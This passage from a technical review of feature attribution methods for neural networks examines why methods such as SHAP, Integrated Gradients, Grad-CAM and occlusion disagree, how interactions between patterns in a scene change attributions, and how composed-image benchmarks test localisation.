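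LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also agreed poorly. Too few samples are unlikely to explain the poor agreement, because Krishna and colleagues used 400 steps for Integrated Gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, both more than usually recommended.

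The gap between 0.90 and 0.001 cannot be attributed to regions alone, because the methods changed too. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar and differ mainly in their weights, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have less in common.

Granularity could still produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose both methods assign the same value to each region, and each method adds its own independent random noise to every pixel. If the noise has 99 times the variance of the region values, the two pixel maps have a correlation of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. Averaging over regions of 1,000 pixels divides the noise variance by 1,000, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.099) = 0.91.

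Multiplying by the input could also push the correlation to zero by reversing signs. Integrated Gradients multiplies its average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and ordinary SmoothGrad does not. Suppose both methods find the same gradient g at each pixel, and the difference d from the baseline is spread evenly around zero and unrelated to g. One map then shows g and the other shows g·d, so the sign is reversed at half the pixels and the correlation between the maps is 0. Taking absolute values restores some of the agreement. For example, if g and d both follow a standard normal distribution, the ordinary correlation between the absolute maps is about 0.62.

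Results on tabular data suggest that this multiplication matters. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but every method with the multiplication disagreed strongly with every method without it. On images, other pairs of gradient methods also agreed poorly, so the multiplication is probably not the whole explanation there. Noise between neighbouring pixels likely contributes. Summing the gradient maps over the outlined regions before comparing them would help separate the two effects.

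### Disagreement without a mistake

Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study in which 25 people compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, rather than the explanation shown. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used measures of faithfulness, which can also contradict one another.

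Koenen and Wright argue that the methods often do not conflict, because they answer different questions. They trained neural networks on artificial tables in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects, one per variable, so they knew how much each variable had contributed in each case. For each variable, they calculated the correlation between its attributions and its true effects across 1,000 test cases.

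The results depended on what each method computes. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, and their correlations with the true contributions were close to zero or negative. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but was unreliable on non-linear ones. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did consistently well with the average input as their baseline. Two methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines also did consistently well.

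Methods can do equally well on this test and still rank the features of a single case differently. Suppose two variables have averages of 2 and 0, and both have a coefficient of 1. In a case where their values are 2.1 and 0.5, a zero baseline gives attributions of 2.1 and 0.5, so the first variable ranks higher. Using the averages as the baseline gives attributions of 0.1 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher. But across all cases, the first variable's attributions under the two baselines differ only by a constant of 2, so their correlation is 1.

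Koenen and Wright therefore blame the disagreement on magnitude-based rankings as well as baselines. Their test follows a single feature through many cases, so it is closer to a comparison across scenes than a ranking within one image is. But it is weak evidence about real scenes, because the simulations contained no interactions.

A method that measures contributions badly can still be good at finding relevant features. When effects were linear and only 10 of 20 variables affected the outcome, the gradient and SmoothGrad separated relevant from irrelevant variables almost perfectly.

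### Measurements on images and satellite data

An older study from agriculture and forestry also found little agreement between methods. In *Challenging the Black Box*, Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel and colleagues (2024) trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to identify wood species in microscope images and fertiliser treatments in drone photographs of wheat and rye. They calculated the ordinary correlation between every pair of maps, pixel by pixel, and it averaged 0.17 for wood and 0.10 for crops. On the wood images, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agreed best, but their correlation was barely above 0.4. Both methods build their maps from the activations of a late layer, whereas most of the others send gradients back through more of the network.

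An average correlation doesn't show where the maps differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined this on malaria-infected blood smears. For one network (EfficientNet-B0), Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agreed on the centre of the parasite and differed mainly around its outer edge. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agreed and disagreed in scattered dots all over the image. Disagreement about the parasite's edge matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the model used the parasite. Scattered disagreement is harder to interpret, though averaging over regions might remove some of it.

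For vision transformers, most of the evidence is less direct. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) shows examples from a ResNet and a vision transformer in which each method highlights different pixels, but these cannot establish how common such disagreement is.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues scores maps against objects instead of against each other, but its results give a rough minimum for how often two methods disagree. For 1,000 photographs, they recorded how often the highest value of each map fell inside a box around the object. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, this happened with 93% of Grad-CAM maps but only 49% of maps from its variant Grad-CAM++, so in at least 44% of photographs one map peaked inside the box and the other outside it. The two methods seem interchangeable on the convolutional network ResNet-50, where the figures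 were 98% and 97% and the minimum is only 1%.

In *Illusion of Explainability* (November 2026), Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues compared attributions to spectral bands, the ranges of wavelengths that a sensor records. Their network combined convolutions with attention across dates to classify seven crops in France from ten Sentinel-2 satellite bands. For each crop, they ranked the bands by three methods, including GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the image and many real examples. The table gives the rank correlation between methods, averaged across crops, for the original bands and for a new model trained on ten uncorrelated mixtures of them.

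| Methods compared | Original bands | Uncorrelated mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values and occlusion | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GradientSHAP and occlusion | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| GradientSHAP and Shapley values | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Tahiliani and colleagues conclude that correlation between bands accounts for most of the disagreement. When two bands carry nearly the same information, methods can divide the credit between them differently. This is plausible, but the methods also differed in other ways. Shapley values and occlusion replaced bands with zeros, while GradientSHAP used real crop histories as baselines and took absolute values.

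Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same granularity, then comparing how each handles absent features. GradientSHAP and occlusion explained the same crops and bands, but they would handle absent features differently.

Even with one method, the ranking of the bands depended on how Tahiliani and colleagues combined the values from different crops. Averaging signed Shapley values ranked a red-edge band (between visible red and infrared) first. Averaging absolute values ranked a near-infrared band first, and rescaling each crop's values before averaging ranked the red band first. These are scores for whole bands, so they don't show how far maps of a single scene would differ.

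### Models that predict alike

Differences between equally accurate models can be as large as differences between methods. For their retrained networks, Woerl and colleagues divided the strength of the average map by the strength of the variation around it. If this ratio is r and the variation is independent between copies, r²/(1 + r²) roughly estimates the expected similarity between the maps of two retrained copies, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The table applies this formula to their results for ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs.

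| Method | Ratio r | Estimated similarity of two copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, early layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

The estimates somewhat overstate Grad-CAM's stability, because maps without negative values overlap to some extent even when they are unrelated. Still, Grad-CAM was the only method whose ratio exceeded 1 in any of the experiments. The last two rows use the same formula, so much of the stability comes from the layer and its coarse grid. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, and Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may vary more partly because it responds more specifically to the features each network uses. They left vision transformers to future work.

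*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, from March 2026, compares the attributions of different kinds of model. It uses four tree-based models and a logistic regression, trained on each of 24 tabular datasets, and includes only the cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

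The study attributes this gap of 0.261 to the kind of model, since trees can represent interactions that a linear model cannot. However, part of the gap may come from the attribution methods, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. In a repeat of the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap fell to 0.078. According to the study, this is because LIME's linear fits hide some of the differences between models.

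In a controlled experiment with fixed training data, two copies of the tree-based model XGBoost with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The experiment is less decisive because XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the different seeds probably produced the same model twice.

The results for neural networks are more relevant to image models. Attributions from two small neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly more than the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree-based model. For neural networks on tabular data, retraining the same kind of model changed the attributions almost as much as switching to a different kind.

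Architecture seems to matter more on images. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks that predict judgments of image authenticity. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures correlated moderately, and much less than maps from networks with the same architecture. The correlations also varied widely from image to image, so the average is a poor guide to any one map.

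Two nearly identical rankings can lead to opposite conclusions about which bands to choose for a new sensor. Tahiliani and colleagues trained their crop model twice with the same code and random seed, but small differences in the graphics processor's calculations led to two different models. Both reached an average overlap of 0.91 between predicted and actual crop areas. Their Shapley rankings of the ten bands had a correlation of 0.92, and their top fives differed by one band. Tahiliani and colleagues then trained new models on only the top five or bottom five bands of each ranking. The first ranking's top five gave a lower overlap than its bottom five (0.889 against 0.905), while the second ranking's top five gave a higher overlap than its bottom five (0.905 against 0.898).

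## How patterns in one scene change each other's attributions

When the rest of a scene changes, a pattern's attribution can rise or fall, depending on how the model combines the patterns. In the following examples, a and b are the strengths of two patterns, A and B. A strength of zero means the pattern is absent, and the baseline is a scene with neither pattern. Only b changes.

### Two patterns that supply the same evidence

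Suppose one wetland is enough to raise a model's score for protected land to 1, and a second wetland adds nothing:

f = a + b − ab

If A is the only wetland, the gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all assign it 1. If B is there too, the score is still 1, but A's attribution falls:

- The gradient for A is 1 − b, which is now 0.
- Occlusion also gives 0, because the score stays at 1 when A disappears.
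- Integrated Gradients averages 1 − α along the path from the baseline, which gives 1/2.
- The Shapley value is 1/2 as well, because A adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second.

An occlusion map of this scene is blank at both wetlands, although the score would drop from 1 to 0 if both disappeared.

With n wetlands, the score is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ). Integrated Gradients averages (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ over α from 0 to 1, which gives each wetland 1/n. The Shapley value is also 1/n, because only the first wetland added changes the score and each is equally likely to be first. A lone wetland therefore gets an attribution of 1, while each of twenty wetlands gets 0.05. Someone who marks everything above 0.5 would mark the lone wetland but miss all twenty in the other scene.

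This kind of redundancy is easy to build into a network. If each pattern is either fully present or absent, a + b − ab equals the larger of a and b, so a network that keeps only the strongest response to a pattern anywhere in the image treats copies this way.

### Patterns that count only together

A model might give a high score for "harbour" only if a scene contains both ships and a quay:

f = ab

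If A is alone, all four methods assign it 0. If B is also present, the gradient and occlusion assign A 1, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign it 1/2. Adding B therefore raises A's attribution, whereas adding a second wetland lowered it. When A is alone, the plain gradient also highlights the empty place where B would have to appear, because the derivative with respect to b equals a, which is 1.

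Most scenes mix separate and joint effects. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a model that recognises a study room:

f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

With all three objects present, the score is 5. Shapley values assign 3.67 to the book and 0.67 each to the desk and the lamp, while occlusion assigns 5 to the book and 2 to each of the others. If someone removes the lamp, both methods give the book 3 and the desk 0, although neither object has changed. Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen methods, including Grad-CAM and several kinds of relevance propagation, compute weighted sums of such separate and joint effects, so the methods differ mainly in the weights.

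### Patterns that support rival classes

B can also be evidence for a different class. If a model has two classes with logits a and b, softmax gives the first class this probability:

p = sigmoid(a − b)

The table shows A's attribution when a is 4 and the rival pattern B grows stronger.

| b | Probability p | Gradient of p | Occlusion, drop in p | Integrated Gradients of p | Shapley value of p | Occlusion, drop in logit |
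| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 4 |

The gradient for A equals p(1 − p). It rises fourteenfold because B pulls the probability away from the flat end of the sigmoid, where small changes have little effect. Occlusion first rises and then falls back, since at b = 4 the probability is only 0.50 even with A present. Integrated Gradients keeps rising and ends with 1 for A and −1 for B. The methods therefore give A attributions of different sizes, and when b grows from 2 to 4, A's attribution falls under occlusion but rises under the other two methods.

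### Logits or probabilities as the target

The drop in the logit stays at 4 throughout because a − b is a plain difference, and the two patterns interact only through the sigmoid. The sigmoid can also make unrelated patterns look redundant. Suppose a mountainside adds 4 to the logit for protected land, a wetland adds 2, and the rest of the scene contributes −2. The wetland adds the same 2 to the logit with or without the mountainside, but it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.50 without the mountainside and only from 0.88 to 0.98 with it.

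This favours the logit for comparisons across scenes, but a logit map can include evidence that doesn't separate the class from its rivals. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, Cai found that Grad-CAM highlighted the dog as well when the target was the logit for *tiger cat*. With the probability as the target, it did not. The reason is the relation between logit and probability gradients that Woerl and colleagues showed. Cai derives its form for Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU, with a sum over all other classes k:

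probability map of c = p_c · Σₖ pₖ · (logit map of c − logit map of k)

The dog disappears from the cat's probability map because its region is stronger in the boxer's logit map than in the cat's. But the cat's value in the probability map then depends on whether there is a dog. Suppose these are the only two classes, and the cat's logit map exceeds the boxer's by 4 at the cat's position. If both classes have a probability of 0.5, the cat's value is 0.5 · 0.5 · 4 = 1. If removing the dog raises the probability of *tiger cat* to 0.98, the value falls to 0.98 · 0.02 · 4, or about 0.08. In a more extreme case, ResNet-18 classified a photograph as *axolotl* with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map correctly highlighted the animal, but the probability map did not.

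A second problem with logits is that training on probabilities doesn't fully determine them, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the consequence with a network altered so that the added amount depends strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The alteration didn't change the probabilities or the Grad-CAM maps based on them, but it strongly distorted the maps based on logits.

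Cai proposes using the sum of the logit and the log probability as the target. Maps for this target highlighted the cat without the dog, and also highlighted the axolotl. However, the sum still contains the plain logit, so a shift of all logits can distort its maps. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* suggests choosing the target according to the attribution method. Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish, may do better with logits, while path methods such as Integrated Gradients may give more robust results with probabilities.

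Another option is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For a model with a single sigmoid output, these equal the logit. With several classes, they equal the class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the log-odds, and their gradient doesn't vanish merely because the model is confident. They still depend on the largest of the other logits, so using them reduces the effect of context without removing it.

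### A model in which the rest of the scene makes no difference

Some networks average each feature map over all positions and then apply a single linear layer. With Z positions and a weight wₖ for channel k, the logit is:

logit = bias + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σ over all positions of Aₖ(u,v)

The derivative of the logit with respect to Aₖ is wₖ/Z at every position and in every image. Grad-CAM averages these identical derivatives, so its weights are fixed once the model is trained. Suppose two channels have weights of 2 and −1 on a grid of 8 by 8 positions. A position with activations of 3 and 1 gets (2 · 3 − 1 · 1)/64 = 0.078, whatever the other 63 positions contain. Twenty such positions get 0.078 each and together add 1.56 to the logit.

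This holds only for the logit. If the target is the probability from a single sigmoid output, the whole map is multiplied by p(1 − p), which can differ fourteenfold between scenes, as in the table above. The last part of the network must also be additive, and in many models it isn't. In their landscape study, Stomberg and colleagues computed attributions at a layer followed by three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with a non-linear function in between. After the three convolutions, each value already depends on an area of 53 by 53 positions.

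A pattern's attribution can vary even when the weights are constant, because its activation can depend on its surroundings in at least three ways.

The first is the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect an activation. One filter of three by three pixels covers a pixel and its immediate neighbours, two such layers in a row cover five by five pixels, and each reduction in resolution widens the receptive field further. A wetland beside a road can therefore have a different activation from an identical wetland beside a forest.

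Attention has a longer reach, since each patch in a vision transformer can use information from every other patch. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of this reach in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, by restricting attention to either nearby or distant patches. Interactions between patches more than two patches apart were both necessary and sufficient for the summary vector that represents the whole image. Another transformer, ViT-B/16, depended less on distant patches, so the strength of these long-range interactions varies between models.

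The attention weights of one patch also have to sum to 1, so two equally relevant patches that share the weight get 1/2 each, and if a third appears, each gets 1/3. *Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition* (2026) shows attention in a standard transformer spreading widely over a photograph of a fish, and sometimes falling strongly on corners or unrelated objects. VisionScreen, the alternative it proposes, rejects patches of low relevance and concentrates more on the fish. These examples are single images, and an attention weight is not an attribution, but they show how an unrelated object could contribute to a pattern's activation.

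Normalisation layers are the third way one pattern can change another's attribution. Batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, so it rescales every new image in the same way. Instance and group normalisation calculate the mean and standard deviation from the image itself. Suppose a channel has the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions. Instance normalisation turns the 4 into 1.73. If a second position also has the value 4, the first becomes 1.00 instead. Layer normalisation in vision transformers usually rescales each patch separately, so it doesn't mix patches by itself.

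### The pairwise interaction index

Four scores are enough to measure whether two patterns interact:

interaction = f(both) − f(only A) − f(only B) + f(neither)

| Case | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy, a + b − ab | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Conjunction, ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Additive, a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Competition, a = 4, b = 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 | +0.28 |
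| Competition, a = 4, b = 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, the index is also the difference between what A adds when B is present and what A adds when B is absent, so it measures exactly how much B changes A's occlusion result. Other patterns can stay in the scene during all four measurements, so the index can measure this effect in a real landscape instead of an empty one.

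The sign of the interaction index is easy to misread. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which measures interactions between image patches and the words of a question, interprets negative values as conflict or redundancy. But in the competition example, the index is positive even though B is evidence against A's class, because B lowers the probability of that class and leaves A more room to raise it. An index of zero does not prove that A and B are independent either. At b = 4, the occlusion drop is the same as without B, but the gradient is fourteen times larger.

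The index also explains the earlier results. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of effect. The pure effect is what A adds to the empty baseline, ignoring interactions. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which divides each interaction equally among its members. The full effect is what occlusion measures, which includes every interaction in full. For two wetlands, A's pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −1, so A's partial effect is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and its full effect is 1 − 1 = 0. For the ships and the quay, the pure, partial and full effects are 0, 1/2 and 1.

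With three wetlands, A takes part in two pairwise interactions of −1 and one three-way interaction of +1. Its Shapley value is 1 − 2/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, and its occlusion result is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. With twenty wetlands, the same sum for A has more than half a million terms.

### Reporting interactions separately

Interaction-aware methods assign one number to each pattern and a separate number to each pair of patterns. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines a version in which a pattern's own number is its pure effect, measured with no other patterns present. A wetland therefore keeps the value 1 however many other wetlands there are, as long as the model and baseline stay the same. For each pair, the method computes the interaction index with only the patterns that arrived before both members present, then averages the result over all possible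 orders of arrival.

Other indices handle the same scene differently. The table compares three of them for three interchangeable wetlands.

| Index | Each wetland | Each pair | Sum of all numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction index is not complete, because its individual values already sum to the score of 1 before the pairwise values are added. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that this can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) instead choose the individual and pairwise values that best predict the score for every subset of patterns. They object that the Shapley–Taylor index assigns all interactions of three or more patterns to the pairs, which distorts both the individual and pairwise values.

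Their objection is fair, but Faith-Shap's better fit comes with context dependence. With only two wetlands, it gives each wetland 1 and the pair −1. Adding a third wetland changes these values to 5/6 and −1/2. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the individual values fixed, but the third wetland still changes its pairwise value from −1 to −2/3. A fixed individual value can also miss much of an object's effect. In the harbour example, the ships' individual value is always 0, so a map of individual values would leave them out entirely.

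The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of regions. A scene with 64 regions has 2,016 pairs, which no single heatmap can show. Computing the pure interaction for every pair takes 2,081 altered images, including the empty one and the 64 with a single region. Computing exact Shapley-type indices, like computing exact Shapley values, would take about 18 quintillion images.

Researchers avoid this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to search for important interactions without listing all of them, and its running time did not grow with the number of features the way the running times of ordinary indices did. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), tested 2 to 8 times n · log₂(n) masks for n features, which would be 768 to 3,072 masks for 64 regions. It was about five times faster than SPEX on CLIP-ViT-B/32, a model that links images with text.

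As a simpler shortcut, Dhamdhere and colleagues compute interactions only among features with high Shapley values or Integrated Gradients attributions. This can miss the most redundant patterns. For example, when twenty wetlands each have an attribution of 0.05, a threshold might exclude all of them before the method computes any interactions.

### Regions where explanations agree

An alternative to listing interactions is to divide the data so that few remain within each part. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) searches for regions of the input space in which pure and full effects are nearly the same. The input space contains all possible inputs, so a region here is a group of similar inputs, not an area of an image.

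Their example is a model with four features:

f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

Here x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x₁ averages zero. For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the full effect of x₁ is 6. Its pure effect is 0, because averaging over the other features cancels the positive and negative values of x₂. If the cases with x₂ = 1 form their own region, both effects are 6 for this case. In the other region, where x₂ = −1, both effects are −6 for a case with x₁ = 2.

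GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. It tries several cut points for each feature, measures the disagreement on both sides, and keeps the cut that most reduces the total. It repeats this within each part until it reaches a maximum depth or the regions become too small. It then undoes splits that reduced the disagreement too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, such as time and temperature. One useful split separates working days, when rentals peak during rush hours, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The table shows how much of the original disagreement between pure and full effects remained on test data, as a range across three kinds of model.

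| Depth of the tree | Effects on single predictions | Importance for overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26–30% | 36–42% |
| 2 | 10–12% | 12–16% |
| 3 | 3–4% | 3–6% |

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions, so this is a large improvement for a modest increase in complexity. The method can also reduce disagreement that comes from correlated features, though 11% to 16% of it remained at depth 3 in some comparisons.

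These results are for tabular data. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that an extension to images could treat concepts as features, such as whether a scene contains a wetland. Such an extension would work best where an effect changes abruptly. In the competition example, A's effect changes gradually with the strength of B, so close agreement could require many regions. Memory is another limit, because the search combines every case with every other case. With 1,000 cases and ten features, the search needs ten million model outputs.

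Even when methods agree, their attributions may not be comparable across scenes. For the redundant wetlands, GRANITE could separate scenes with B from scenes without it. When B is present, the score is always 1, so A's effect is 0 by every measure. When B is absent, A has an effect, and the measures agree on its size. A still gets different numbers in the two regions, but the reader knows which context each number belongs to.

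### Whether context dependence is an error

For the formulas in this section, the attributions change with context, but they still correctly measure what each method is defined to measure. When the second wetland is present, removing the first does not change the score, so an occlusion result of 0 is correct. Sarpong and Commey call the effect of changing the baseline "disagreement without error", and the phrase applies equally well to a change of context.

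Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. A variable should receive all of the effect it has on its own, only the members of an interaction should share its effect, and their shares should add up to that full effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three. Occlusion fails the third because it credits every member with the interaction's full effect. A method that follows these principles has to change A's attribution whenever a scene adds a new interaction that includes A, unless several changes cancel.

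The error usually comes later, when someone treats a result about one scene as a property of the pattern. A conservation office that wants to know whether the model counts ponds as evidence for protection needs something closer to the pure effect. An occlusion map shows whether the score would hold up if one pond were removed, so an office that relies on it will wrongly conclude that the model ignores ponds wherever there are many of them.

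Some context dependence comes from the procedure. For example, the distorted maps for the altered network with shifted logits reflect a quantity that has no effect on its probabilities. A replacement value can also add misleading evidence, and in flood maps it can reverse the sign of an attribution. Tests on grids of several photographs help separate such artefacts from real interactions, because the researchers know which photograph contains the target class.

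A faithful attribution map can reveal a fault in the model. Suppose a quarry in a distant corner of a tile halves the attribution of a wetland, and the four scores in the interaction index show that the quarry is responsible. If ecologists see no reason why the two should be related, the model needs correcting, and smoothing the difference out of the map would only hide the problem.

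## Tests on composed images where the right answer is known

When two maps of an ordinary photograph disagree, nobody knows which pixels the model used. Object outlines are a poor substitute for that knowledge, because models also use backgrounds and a large object is easy to hit by accident. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a random pixel falls inside the box around the object 61% of the time, so the 49% that Grad-CAM++ reached on ViT-B/16 was worse than chance.

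Researchers compose images from parts so that they know the right answer. They know which parts can affect the target score if they control the network's connections, and which parts help to predict the class if they control the training data. A part can affect the score without helping to predict the class, so a method may do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Four photographs in a grid

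Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged photographs of four different classes in a two-by-two grid. They used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. For each class in the grid, they calculated the grid pointing game score, which ignores negative attributions:

score = positive attribution in the target's cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

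If the target's cell gets 6 and the other three get 1, 2 and 1, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. *How to Probe* (2025) still uses the test, with nine photographs per grid, which lowers the score of a uniform map to 0.11.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because all four photographs can affect every class score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, occlusion highlighted both dogs when the target was only one of the breeds. The breeds look similar enough that the second dog influenced the target's class score.

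Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter setting called DiFull ("fully disconnected"). Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network. Each class score then depends on a single cell, so any attribution to the other cells is wrong. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so a method that highlights everything resembling that class, whether or not the model used it, will highlight both.

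The first study used VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), covered seven convolutional networks with 2,000 maps per method and setting. Rao and colleagues published the scores as box plots, so the table describes approximate levels.

| Method | Ordinary grid, input layer | Ordinary grid, final layer | DiFull |
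| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Little better than 0.25 | High | Near 1 at all layers |
| Grad-CAM | Very low | High | Credits both copies of the class |
| Occlusion | Good on about half the grids | High | Near 1, slightly lower at later layers |
| RISE (random masks) | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| LRP, positive contributions only | High | High | Near 1 |

Gradient methods pass DiFull because the gradient is zero in a disconnected cell. Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations. For example, if a channel has a gradient of 1 throughout the target's cell and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.25. If its activation is 4 in both copies of the class, both get an attribution of 1, although only one copy can affect the score. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM share this fault, while LayerCAM avoids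 it by not averaging.

An attribution map can get a perfect DiFull score without showing which part of the photograph mattered, because the test can't check attributions inside the target's cell. For example, the plain gradient at the final layer of ResNet152 scores perfectly even though it has the same value at every position in that cell.

LRP scored well at the input layer only when its propagation rule strongly favoured positive contributions. Rao and colleagues suggest that such rules carry the signs from the final layer back to the input, so LRP's good localisation at the input comes from the final layer. They also built a network that gives the same outputs as the original but makes LRP highlight the wrong cells. Suppose the target's cell contributes 2 to a unit, and two added neurons contribute +98 and −98 from the disconnected cells. The unit's total is still 2, but a rule that counts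 only positive contributions sends 98% of the relevance to cells that have no influence.

### Differences that shrink at equal layers

Rao and colleagues also ran every method at the same layers, to separate the effect of the method's formula from the effect of the layer. At the final layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last part of the network.

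This result is almost inevitable on ResNet152, because the network ends in an average over positions and a linear layer. With that ending, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and Grad-CAM all multiply the same activations by the same weights. The only difference is that Grad-CAM removes negative values, which do not affect the score. The similar result on VGG19 is stronger evidence, because non-linear layers follow its last convolution.

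Smoothing can bring an input-layer map closer to a final-layer one. Rao and colleagues smoothed the input-layer maps and measured how their scores across grids correlated with those of Grad-CAM at the final layer. The columns give the width of the smoothing filter in pixels.

| Method and network | None | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
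| Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

In the 2022 study, the correlation for Integrated Gradients on VGG11 rose from 0.34 to 0.80. This correlation measures whether two methods do well and badly on the same grids, so their maps could still differ. The smaller gains on ResNet152 probably come from batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero and so mixes up the signs of contributions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG19 also removed the benefit of smoothing for gradient times input.

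The best filter was more than half the width of each photograph in the grid. On a satellite image with 10-metre pixels, it would span 1.3 kilometres, which is too coarse for roads or small ponds.

Later work broadly supports the point about comparing methods on equal terms. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) again found LRP ahead at the input layer and Grad-CAM ahead at the final layer, except on the transformer ViT-B/16. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared methods on ordinary photographs by checking whether a map's highest value fell on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP had an unfair advantage because they give a whole region the same value, and the test counted a hit if any part of that region touched the object. Choosing a single pixel from the region removed most of this advantage. When the study averaged all maps over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels,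 the gaps between the leading methods narrowed.

### How random masks credit the wrong cell

RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records the target score each time. A cell's attribution is the sum of the scores from the images in which it was visible, divided by the number of masks and by the probability p that a cell is visible. As the number of masks grows, this approaches the average score over the images in which the cell was visible.

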